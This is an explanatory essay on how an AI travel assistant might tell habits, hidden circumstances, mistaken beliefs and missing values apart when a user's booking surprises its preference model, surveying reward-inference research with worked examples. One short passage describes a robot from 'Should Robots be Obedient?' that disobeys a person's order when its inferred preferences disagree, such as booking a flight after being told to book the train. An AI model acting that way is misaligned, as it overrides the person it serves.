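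Regular blood donors remained willing to donate after seeing other donors faint, which Wood and colleagues present as an example of habit making people slow to respond to new information. But a donor might be glad of a habit that keeps a moment's fear from overriding something they care about. The same slowness can keep people acting on a value they still hold or on one they no longer hold, so the claim that habits reveal nothing about values is too strong.

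An assistant can sometimes tell whether someone is acting from habit without asking. If the train fare on Ana's weekly route doubles and she switches to the coach, she was responding to what the train offered. If she keeps taking the train, habit is one explanation, but the snack experiments give reason not to accept it too quickly. She may not have noticed the new fare, or she may value something about the train that the model leaves out, such as a table to work at.

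### How people explain habitual acts

People tend to explain their habits by pointing to how they felt. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied coffee drinking among 112 American students. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, participants rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink coffee. The researchers then recorded participants' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. They also ran an online experiment on helping with 809 adults. Across the two studies, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states did, but participants' explanations emphasised inner states. Mazar and Wood found that people still overlooked habit when offered money for accuracy, and when explaining someone else's behaviour.

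The strength of a coffee habit may predict how often someone drinks coffee without being what caused each cup. Someone who loves coffee will drink it often and so form a strong habit, which will then predict their drinking partly because they love coffee. But the gap between how people explain their actions and what predicts those actions is still a problem for an assistant that takes answers at face value. Ana might say that she felt like a relaxing journey when she had actually opened the rail website without thinking, and the assistant would then add relaxation to its list of her values.

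At the earlier base rates, about 30 of 127 questions about surprising train bookings would concern habits and 24 would concern missing values. If Ana named a value in half of the habit cases, the assistant would collect about 15 values that had played no part in her bookings. If 60% of her answers about missing values were informative, as assumed before, it would learn of a real missing value about 14 times. Many of those answers would name the same value, so repetition would help to distinguish it from passing moods, but that check would fail for a person who always explains a habit in the same way.

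A more specific question might help. In the diary study, Wood and colleagues also asked students whether each action was a habit. The students were more likely to say yes to actions they performed often, in the same place and with little thought, which are much the same signs researchers use to identify habits. So people who would not give habit as a reason may still recognise a habit when asked about it. The assistant could ask Ana whether she compared the options or booked the way she usually does, and ask "why the train?" only if she compared them.

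## Circumstances and beliefs that the model cannot see

Suppose Ana says that she compared the options and chose the train on purpose. The assistant may still be right about her values, because something it has no record of may have made the train the better choice this time. This could happen in at least four ways:

- **Her circumstances had changed.** She was travelling with a cello, which would have had to go in the hold. The assistant should suggest trains when she has the cello and flights when she doesn't.
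- **Her options were different.** The flight was full. Her booking says nothing about what she would do with a seat available.
- **Her information was wrong.** She thought the airline had cancelled the flight. The assistant should tell her that it hadn't, in case she can still change her ticket.
- **The choice meant something different.** A colleague who campaigns against flying was looking at her screen. She might well have flown if she had booked at home.

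At the earlier base rates, the assistant would ask 127 questions over 1,000 trips. Unseen circumstances and beliefs would cause about 30 of them, and missing values would cause 24. Unseen circumstances and beliefs fit the way economists interpret the Boltzmann formula, as Rawat and Rust describe it. In that interpretation, a choice looks random only because the observer sees less than the person choosing.

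### Choices that only look inconsistent

Economists have often judged whether people are rational by checking whether their choices are consistent. One of the weakest tests is Chernoff's condition, under which someone who chooses x and rejects y from a short list should not choose y and reject x when the list gets longer.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that no test of this kind can stand on its own. In the best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write her choices as

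$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}$$

where x is taking nothing, y is an apple and z is another apple. She breaks Chernoff's condition, but there is nothing odd about her behaviour. Taking the last apple is rude, and taking one of two isn't.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but not if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that this example works differently from the one about apples. The number of apples changes whether taking one is polite. The offer of cocaine doesn't change what tea is, but the guest learns something about the host from it. Ana's colleague is like the last apple. Her belief about the cancelled flight is closer to the tea example, because she and the guest both choose based on what they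 think an option will lead to.

As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain Sen's reasoning, the guest's choices break the condition if we describe her options simply as fruit, but they look reasonable once we know that she cares about manners. So we cannot tell whether breaking the condition is a sign of irrationality until we know what she was trying to do. A violation shows only that the analyst has not described the options as the person sees them, that the person does not choose coherently, or both.

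Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's criticism with the standard theory by adding a list of the options that a norm forbids in each situation and requiring only that the person choose the best of the rest. The guest meets this requirement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that an analyst can write this list only after finding out which norms the guest cares about, which was Sen's point. They also object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, but would still leave the last pear.

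Another way to rescue consistency is to make the whole menu part of each option, so that "an apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" are different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that no set of choices can then fail the tests. A value model that treated every situation as unique would likewise fit anything Ana did, but it could not use one trip to predict another. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons to use consistency conditions, provided something outside the choices justifies them.

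In the Boltzmann choice model, the odds between two options depend only on their utilities, so adding a second apple cannot change the odds between taking nothing and taking the first one. Suppose the guest meets baskets of one and two apples equally often and always behaves as Sen describes. A model that gives each apple the same fixed utility can at best assign a probability of 59% to each of her choices. She follows a strict rule, but the model would treat her choices as close to coin tosses, and with a 10% threshold the assistant would never ask her anything. The effects of a context that the model cannot see therefore look like noise when that context is frequent. The context produces surprises only if it is rare, as it would be if Ana took the cello on one trip in twenty.

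### When the model is wrong about the options

Calculating the probability of a choice with the Boltzmann formula requires a list of the other options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when this list is wrong. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because it has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

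The researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four small grids containing lava. The person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. Regret is how much worse the robot then performed than it would have with the correct set. It is negative when the error happened to help. There were 24 trials for each class of error:

| Class | Routes the robot assumed were available | Who had the best route | Mean regret |
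|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's and some extra | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's and some extra | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's and some extra | Robot's set only | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of the person's and some extra | Robot's set only | 2.06 |

Errors about which routes the person could take did little harm on average when the best route was available to the person. The robot could assume too few options or too many, but the person picks the same route from either set, so swapping the actual and assumed sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both errors are equally likely. The robot still tended to be too sure of its conclusions when it assumed too few options and not sure enough when it assumed too many.

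B3 was about nine times as harmful as B2. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option the robot considers, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. But a few extreme trials account for much of the average. The worst trial had a regret of 24.7, while the median regret in every class was zero.

The full flight could lead to either B error. Suppose Ana's real options were the train and a coach that takes twice as long. If the assistant believes she could have chosen the flight, the train or the coach, it makes a B2 error. It will overestimate how much she likes the train, but it can see that she avoided the slowest option. If it doesn't know about the coach and believes she chose between the flight and the train, it makes a B3 error. It sees her choose the slower and more expensive of the two, which is evidence that she likes slow, expensive trips.

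Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes B3 errors less likely. That is a good reason to include the coach, but the assistant still would not know that the flight was full. It could find this out by checking seat availability at the time of the booking. Without the flight as an option, the train is no longer surprising, so the assistant would not need to ask Ana about it.

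Records of which options were available can't show which ones a person considered. In another test, the simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, as humans might because "goal" can mean "end". The robot treated the goal as just one feature of the grid. The people left out only one route, which avoided the lava altogether, but that omission gave the robot a badly wrong idea of what they wanted (a regret of 0.67).

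The opposite error is easier to catch. If Ana books a ferry that the assistant didn't know existed, her action had zero probability under the model, so it will always trigger a question.

Later research examined wrong assumptions about people more generally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a result by Skalse and Abate that inference based on the Boltzmann model can tolerate a fairly wide range of errors in that model, whereas inference that assumes perfectly optimal choices can tolerate none. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. In its experiments, however, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the model of the person improved, so correcting the list of options is probably worthwhile even if the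 model has other faults.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes people's choices fit how the world really works. Ana's choice breaks this assumption because she mistakenly believed the flight was cancelled and chose sensibly given that belief.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how to infer someone's preferences and beliefs together. Their program considers many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, degree of randomness in their choices and tendency to give in to temptation. It uses Bayes' theorem to work out which of them would probably have acted as the real person did.

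In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. They may have been avoiding temptation. The long route also leads towards a noodle shop, so they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

Here is an example of the inference with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person likes noodles best and, independently, a 50% chance that they think the noodle shop is open. If both are true, they take the long route 80% of the time. Otherwise they take it 10% of the time, because of noise or the doughnuts.

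| | Before | Chance of the long route | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles best, thinks the shop is open | 25% | 80% | 73% |
| Likes noodles best, knows it is closed | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Prefers something else, thinks it is open | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Prefers something else, knows it is closed | 25% | 10% | 9% |

The chance that the person likes noodles best rises from 50% to 82%. An observer who assumed that the person knew the shop was closed would have stayed at 50%, because only the second and fourth rows would be possible. If the person later says that they did know, the chance drops back to 50%. Asking about a belief can therefore change a conclusion about a preference. Likewise, Ana's booking is evidence against the assistant's picture of her values if she knew that the flight was running, but not if she thought the airline had cancelled it.

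Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. Forty people wrote explanations for the noodle shop episode and 31 for a related one. In both cases, the three most common kinds of explanation, which included false beliefs, were the three that the program rated highest. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% chance that this person really preferred the café, since temptation could explain the doughnuts, and 54% of the judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so that result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The judges could also share the program's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority.

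More recent work separates goals from beliefs without listing the possible beliefs in advance. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a person compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure. Moving left leads to a dead end, but the person thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. They therefore prefer the clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid will conclude that they value something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

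$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where r is the reward for each move and V is what the person expects to gain after the clip ends. The person's mistake about the grid raises V on the left and leaves r alone. Under two assumptions about how the person's preferences fit together, Marklund and Van Roy prove that any r and V that reproduce all of the person's choices between clips will give the right goals. The result needs choices between many clips, so it would not help an assistant that has seen one odd booking.

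People also correct their beliefs as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. If Ana had just moved to a new city, her first few bookings might reflect which routes she had heard of more than her values.

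### What a context shift reveals

By definition, a context shift leaves a person's values unchanged. It can still reveal something about those values in some cases, because the model may have little information about them.

The claim is nearly right for the full flight and the false cancellation. Neither case shows whether Ana would choose the train or an available flight, though both suggest that she would rather take the train than stay at home.

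It is wrong for the cello. According to the model's weights, taking the train cost Ana 2.94 units of utility, which is equivalent to 294 euros. Unless the booking was partly noise, keeping the cello out of the hold was worth at least that much to her. The answer "I had my cello with me" also tells the assistant when this matters. It could add a term to the utility of a trip:

$$U = -0.01 \times \text{price} - 0.33 \times \text{hours} - w \times \text{cello} \times \text{flight}$$

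Here "cello" is 1 if she has the cello with her and 0 otherwise, "flight" is 1 for a flight and 0 for a train, and w is at least 2.94. On trips without the cello, the new term is 0, so the predictions don't change. An assistant that recorded only a dislike of flying would get those trips wrong.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) applies this idea to robots. A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person cares equally about safety in both cases, and the heat changes only how much the distance matters. To learn such effects, the robot shows the person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. After these questions, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy with simulated users. It performed up to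 15% better when only five to ten ordinary questions were available. In a separate study, 12 people taught the robot their own preferences, which varied.

That robot had the stove's temperature in its data and only had to learn that the temperature mattered. Ana's assistant has no data on luggage, so she has to tell it about the luggage as well as the effect it has.

Reasons can also show when one value gives way to another. The mango lover's choices show that politeness outweighs the desire for a pear, but not the desire for a mango after five years without one. If Ana says that she took the train because her colleague was watching, the assistant learns that her colleague's opinion can matter more to her than eight hours and 30 euros, though it might not matter more than twenty hours.

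The colleague case is the hardest to classify. Ana may have felt pressured into a choice she regrets, or she may sincerely want to be considerate, like Sen's dinner guest. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people can care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Ana might happily take a flight that her employer's travel office had booked, but not want her colleague to see her choose one. A model that scores only the trip would give both flights the same score.

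These answers make asking after a surprise look better than it did when only missing values counted. If half of the 30 answers about unseen circumstances and beliefs also show where a value applies or gives way, the number of informative answers rises from about 14 to about 29. Half is a guess. The right share depends on how many of the 30 cases resemble the cello case and how many resemble the full flight.

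### Asking what was different

When the assistant can't see the context, "What was different this time?" may be a better question than "why?". Ana could truthfully answer "why the train?" with "I wanted to get there safely", and the assistant still wouldn't know when to suggest trains again. If asked what was different, she is more likely to mention the cello, the full flight or the supposed cancellation. The assistant can also check some of these answers. If she says the airline cancelled the flight, it can look up the flight and tell her it is still running.

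The kitchen robot experiment by Wang, Calandra and Klös offers some indirect support. Participants knew the robot's goal and found it more useful to hear about the circumstances, and an assistant whose value model is mostly right is in a similar position.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the idea. Its system looks for two demonstrations of the same task in which the person behaved differently and the instructions don't explain why. In one example, the person guided a robot straight past a shirt on the floor but steered it around a drill. The system prompts a language model, GPT-4, with descriptions of both scenes to find a preference that could explain the difference. If GPT-4's answer is uncertain, the system queries the person. Comparing two scenes helps because it rules out most of the huge number of preferences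 that would fit either scene alone. After seeing only the drill, the robot also avoided a laptop but walked over a pair of trousers, which suggests it had learned roughly which objects the preference covered.

In a study with 12 participants, people found it easier and less frustrating to describe a preference in words than to edit a list of relevant features. Robots that used these descriptions also did better than robots that relied on a language model without asking. But the participants were describing preferences for invented scenarios, not explaining something surprising they had just done. Peng and colleagues did not compare "what was different?" with "why?", so it is a plausible guess that one wording works better than the other.

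The question also assumes that something was different. If Ana has always cared about emissions and this was the first trip on which they changed her choice, she might mention the rain to be helpful, and the assistant would start suggesting trains in wet weather. The assistant should therefore make clear that "nothing" is an acceptable answer. That answer would suggest that the model is missing one of her values or that her values have changed. Change-point surprise could not distinguish a change in circumstances from a change in values, because a month of concerts with the cello would also raise it.

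If Ana names a difference, the assistant can ask whether she would have flown without it. If she says yes, the assistant can limit what it has learned to trips with the cello. If she says no, something else made her prefer the train, and the assistant still has to find out what. She may be wrong about what she would have done, but the assistant can check her answer against her next trip without the cello.

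## Values that are missing from the model

Ana might answer that nothing was different, and that she would have taken the train anyway because she wants to cut her emissions. A model that contains only price and duration can't represent that reason, whatever its settings. Robotics researchers call this problem hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that the true explanation is not among those the system considers. A stated reason could add the most in this situation, so it matters a great deal whether a system can recognize it.

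### Why ordinary updating misses the problem

A value model that spreads its probability over many hypotheses can still become nearly certain of one that predicted a person's action badly, because the probabilities always add up to 1, even when every hypothesis predicted badly. Suppose the assistant has two equally probable hypotheses about how Ana trades price against time. Under the first, the chance that she would book the train was 1 in 1,000, and under the second it was 1 in 100,000. After she books it, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 99%.

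The booking's overall probability, averaged over both hypotheses, is only about 0.05%, which is a sign that something is wrong with the model. The update divides by this number to make the new probabilities add up to 1, after which the assistant doesn't use it. The booking's surprisal (11 bits) is calculated from the same number, so an assistant that records surprisal keeps evidence that its updated beliefs no longer contain.

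*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) describes a possible result of the overconfidence. The robot in that paper infers a person's preferences from their orders, then does what it thinks they would prefer, even if they ordered something else. It disobeys the person's first order if none of its hypotheses about their preferences makes that order the best choice. An assistant built this way would book the flight after the person told it to book the train.

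### Inferring β along with the weights

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that considers whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which one. Designers usually fix β, the reliability of a person's choices, in advance, but this robot infers it together with the weights and treats a low value as low confidence in its own model. If a person does something that is poor under every set of weights, random choice (β = 0) predicts it better than any of them, so the estimate of β drops.

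The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for each combination of a set of weights θ and a value of β. When the person does u, it applies Bayes' theorem to all the combinations at once:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) = \frac{P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)}{\sum_{\bar\theta, \bar\beta} P(u \mid \bar\theta, \bar\beta)\, b(\bar\theta, \bar\beta)}$$

P(u | θ, β) comes from the Boltzmann choice model. Since only the product of β and the weights matters, the method gives every set of weights the same overall length, which makes the values of β comparable. The robot flags the action as unexplained if

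$$\arg\max_\beta\, b'(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

In words, the most probable β must be below a threshold ε whichever weights the robot assumes.

A small example with Ana shows how the flag works. Suppose her assistant considers three sets of weights and three values of β, and starts with all nine combinations equally probable. It counts 30 euros as one unit and eight hours as one unit. In one case, Ana chooses a coach that is one unit cheaper and one unit slower than the flight. In the other, she chooses the train, which is one unit more expensive and one unit slower than the flight. Each half of the table shows the assistant's beliefs after one of these bookings.

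| Ana cares about | Coach: β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Train: β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 12% | 16% | 22% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Time only | 11% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Both equally | 11% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 9% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.5, choosing the coach raises no flag, because someone who cares only about price would reliably choose it. Choosing the train raises one, because the lowest β is the most probable under all three sets of weights.

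The assistant would raise the same flag if Ana had booked the wrong option by mistake. It can't tell a mistake from a value missing from its model, because it only knows that she had two options and booked the one that was worse in both respects. A robot that watches a whole movement has much more evidence, and can sometimes tell a clumsy demonstration from one that serves an unknown purpose.

### Three demonstrations

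Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model has three features: how efficient the movement is, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from a laptop. The robot considers 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

- **A perfect demonstration.** A computer generated the path that best keeps the cup close to the table. The robot put most of its probability on the correct weights, with the highest β available.
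- **A noisy demonstration.** A person guided the arm with the same aim. The robot still favoured the correct weights, but with a somewhat lower β and its probability spread more widely.
- **A demonstration with an unknown aim.** A computer generated the path that best keeps the cup away from the person's body, which is not one of the robot's features. The robot's probability ended up almost evenly spread over all 19 sets of weights, at the lowest values of β.

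The third path was perfect by its own standard but looked almost random to the robot, while the noisy path still resembled one that a particular set of weights would produce. Ana's choice from fifty possible trips could be similarly revealing. If she took a flight slightly worse than the best one, the assistant could attribute that to noise, but noise would be a poor explanation if she took one of the slowest and most expensive trips on the list.

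The researchers then collected real demonstrations from 12 people, who moved the arm from the shelf to the table past the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with a high β, while the other two passed too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every set of weights, and pooling all 12 demonstrations made the robot's lack of confidence even clearer.

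Two further tests went less well. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the people who chose them cared about the laptop. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake on any route where the train is cheaper than the flight. She might take the train to cut her emissions, but a concern for price would explain the booking, so the assistant would have no reason to ask.

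In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's model did include closeness to the table as a feature. The best path by the robot's measure drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. One such demonstration did not clearly identify what they wanted, but all 12 together did. A robot can therefore have low confidence after one demonstration because the designer defined a feature differently from how people think of it.

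### Learning less from unexplained corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. A push gives less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to respond at once, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions the person can push in, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. The estimate is low when much of the push did not affect the features the robot knows about. Suppose the only known feature is height above the table. If someone pushes down with a force of 5 and sideways with a force of 0.5, the difference in the brackets is 0.25. If they push down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4, the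 difference is 16 and β̂ is 1/64 as large. The second person was probably trying to do something other than lower the cup.

The robot then learns more from a push the more likely it is that the known features explain it. If they almost certainly do, the robot changes its weights as usual, and if they almost certainly don't, it leaves the weights unchanged. Bobu and colleagues mention that a robot could also stop and ask for clarification, or discard the unexplained push and carry on.

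Another 12 people tested the scaled learning against a robot with a fixed β. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then pushed the robot's arm to correct its motion.

When the robot lacked the feature, inferring β brought its final path significantly closer to the right one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the inferred β, though they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, because a robot without the cup's angle among its features can avoid drawing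 false conclusions about the table but still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Asking for the missing feature

The push that revealed the missing feature is not enough for the robot to learn it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same method, warns that a single correction is very little data given how many features could be missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) have robots ask targeted questions, but they assume the feature is already on the robot's list of candidates.

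Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, drop that assumption and turn the flag into a request. The procedure has six steps:

1. The robot carries out a task using its current features and weights.
2. If the person pushes the arm, the robot estimates β from the push.
3. If the estimate is at or above a threshold ε, the robot skips to step 6. If it is below, the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a new feature.
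4. The person gives several "feature traces". In each one, they guide the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, they start above the laptop and move away until they are comfortable.
5. The robot trains a small neural network on the traces and adds the result to its features with a weight of zero.
6. The robot updates its weights using the original push, plans a new path and continues.

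The network learns from comparisons. Any position s on a trace should have a higher feature value than a later position s′, and the robot models this with the two-option Boltzmann formula, using the new feature φ in place of utility:

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace of 30 positions contains 435 such pairs, so a handful of movements provides thousands of comparisons. Training also pushes the starting points of different traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another, to put the traces on the same scale.

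Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, to test whether ordinary users could teach features. The pandemic prevented them from using the real robot, so participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, each person gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, which mattered more in front of the person than at their side. The features they taught were far more accurate than randomly initialised ones (p < 0.0001). They were not significantly worse than features taught by the researchers (p = 0.096), although the researchers caution that this does not mean the two were equally good.

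The researchers then tested whether adding a feature helped the robot learn the whole reward. In each of three tasks, the true reward depended on one feature the robot had and one it lacked. They compared their method with a neural network that was given the known features and learned the reward directly from demonstrations. When the researchers did the teaching, their method learned a reward closer to the true one than the network did at every amount of data they tried. Their method also did better when it used features that the 12 participants had taught in the simulator, even though the network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

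In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a robot that started with no features, so its rewards were built entirely from taught ones. Their method still generally came closer to the true reward when the researchers taught the features, but the features taught by the 12 participants were too noisy to give a reliable advantage. If that carries over to Ana, learning one missing value from her is more realistic than building her whole value model from her answers.

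These experiments are good evidence that people can fill a gap once a robot asks, but they tested the teaching much more than how the robot decides when to ask. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so nobody had to work out what the robot was missing. In the reward experiments, the researchers had removed the feature themselves. Neither paper measures how often the robot would ask when nothing was missing, or fail to ask when something was. For the reward experiments, the researchers set the threshold to 0.1 without much tuning, and the right value depends on the robot and the task.

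The method also assumes that people know what they were trying to correct. That is reasonable when someone has just pushed away a robot that was carrying coffee over their laptop. It is less safe with Ana, because she was booking a trip rather than correcting anyone.

Another difference is that the person answers with movements instead of reasons. The robot already records the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, so it can compute distance from a laptop as soon as it learns that this matters. Ana's assistant records only price and duration, so it could not compute emissions even if she showed it a hundred trips ranked by how much they pollute. If she gave emissions as her reason, it could look for the right data.

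### Missing values that look like noise

In Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method, the robot's model can leave out something the person cares about and still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, by treating the difference as slight noise. They call this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method.

In Ana's case the problem appears as soon as the assistant pools her bookings. Suppose she has made 20 trips, each with the same choice between the flight and the slower, more expensive train, and has taken the train once. If the assistant assumes that she cares only about price, the best-fitting β is 2.94 in the units of the table, which gives the train a 5% chance. This is far above the threshold of 0.5, so she looks like a traveller who cares about price and is slightly careless. The best-fitting β would fall below the threshold only if she took the train on more than about 38% of trips.

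The assistant could instead judge each booking separately. It would then ask for a reason after a single train booking, but it would also ask about every slip, and many of its questions would be due to noise. If it pools the bookings, however, it will treat a value that affects one trip in twenty as noise.

A more flexible model makes missing values harder to detect. Suppose the designer adds terms for the weather, the day of the week, the time of departure and hundreds of other details. Ana's first train trip was on a wet Tuesday afternoon, so the model can now explain it as a liking for trains on Tuesdays, in the rain or after lunch. β stays high, so the assistant does not ask for her reasons. The extra detail improves the model's predictions but hides the value that the assistant needs to learn.

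Varied evidence can undo this. Each wrong explanation may fit some of Ana's trips, but eventually none fits them all. For a rough estimate, suppose the model contains 1,000 wrong rules for when she takes the train, and each has an independent 50% chance of matching what she does on any trip. After ten trips, about one of the rules will still fit by luck. After 17, the chance that any of them does is below 1%. With a million wrong rules, getting below 1% takes 27 trips. The number of trips grows slowly compared with the number of rules, but 27 trips could take Ana years. The trips also have to differ, because if she always travels on wet Tuesday afternoons, no number of trips will rule out the weather as her reason. And if she is sometimes careless, the assistant can't reject a rule after one failure, so it needs even more trips.

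The assistant can therefore learn from many trips, but not from one, that none of its hypotheses explains all of Ana's behaviour. It can't learn from them what the missing value is. Bobu and colleagues also concede that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. If Ana books out of habit, or hesitates in a way that the Boltzmann formula does not describe, the best-fitting β will also fall.

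This strengthens the case for asking early. One honest answer could replace dozens of trips, and it could identify the missing value as well as show that one exists. But the assistant has to ask before a flexible model makes the booking unsurprising. As a possible solution, Bobu and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of hypotheses and switching to a more flexible one only if confidence is very low for all of them. The assistant could ask Ana at the moment of switching.

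### Editing the scene and answering in words

Even when a robot asks at the right time, a movement can be an ambiguous answer. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these effects could be the one they wanted.

Two proposals from October 2026 give people other ways to answer. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) has the person change the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in extended reality until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable. Edits can also express preferences unrelated to the robot's path, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

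In Ngui and colleagues' hardest test of this idea, a harmless cup stood next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When the answers were movements of the arm, every model they tried learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the answers were edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right feature, using hand-designed inputs that described where the arm was relative to each object. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area, and the original version of Feature Expansive Reward Learning failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is not yet clear whether other people's edits would be as helpful.

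For Ana, the equivalent of an edit would be a change to the flight. The assistant could ask, "What would have to be different about the flight for you to take it?" If she says "a lower price", the assistant's model may only have the wrong weights. If she says "a cleaner plane", the assistant has learned of a value that was missing from the model. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of question after a surprising choice, and someone who simply likes trains may find it hard to answer.

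*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a way for people to correct a robot in words. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first checks whether the robot's current features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then checks whether the feature should apply more widely, for instance to all electronics, and whether any existing features have become irrelevant.

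The last two steps matter because adding a feature is often not enough. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best, an older method that could only add features scored 1.00 in a simulated task that required only adding a feature. It scored 0.77 when the robot also had to apply the new feature more widely, and 0.59 when it also had to drop an irrelevant feature.

This is closer to asking Ana for a reason. If she says she is cutting her emissions, the assistant could add a feature for emissions, find figures for each route, and consider whether the same concern applies to her hotels. It should be more careful about dropping features. Ana had no reason to mention price when the question was about the train, and she may still care about price a great deal. Unlike the assistant, this system does not have to decide when to ask, because the person volunteers a correction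 after watching the robot.

### When a value changes

The model may also have the right features but outdated weights. Suppose Ana valued an hour at 33 euros while she was working and values it at 10 euros now that she has retired. On one route, the train costs 30 euros less than the flight and takes two hours longer. She used to fly because two hours were worth 66 euros to her, and now she takes the train because they are worth only 20. If the assistant's records contain ten trips from each period, no single set of weights can predict both the flights and the trains. The best fit gives each a 50% chance, so β falls to zero, as it would if a value were missing. Bobu and colleagues leave the case of people who change their minds to future work.

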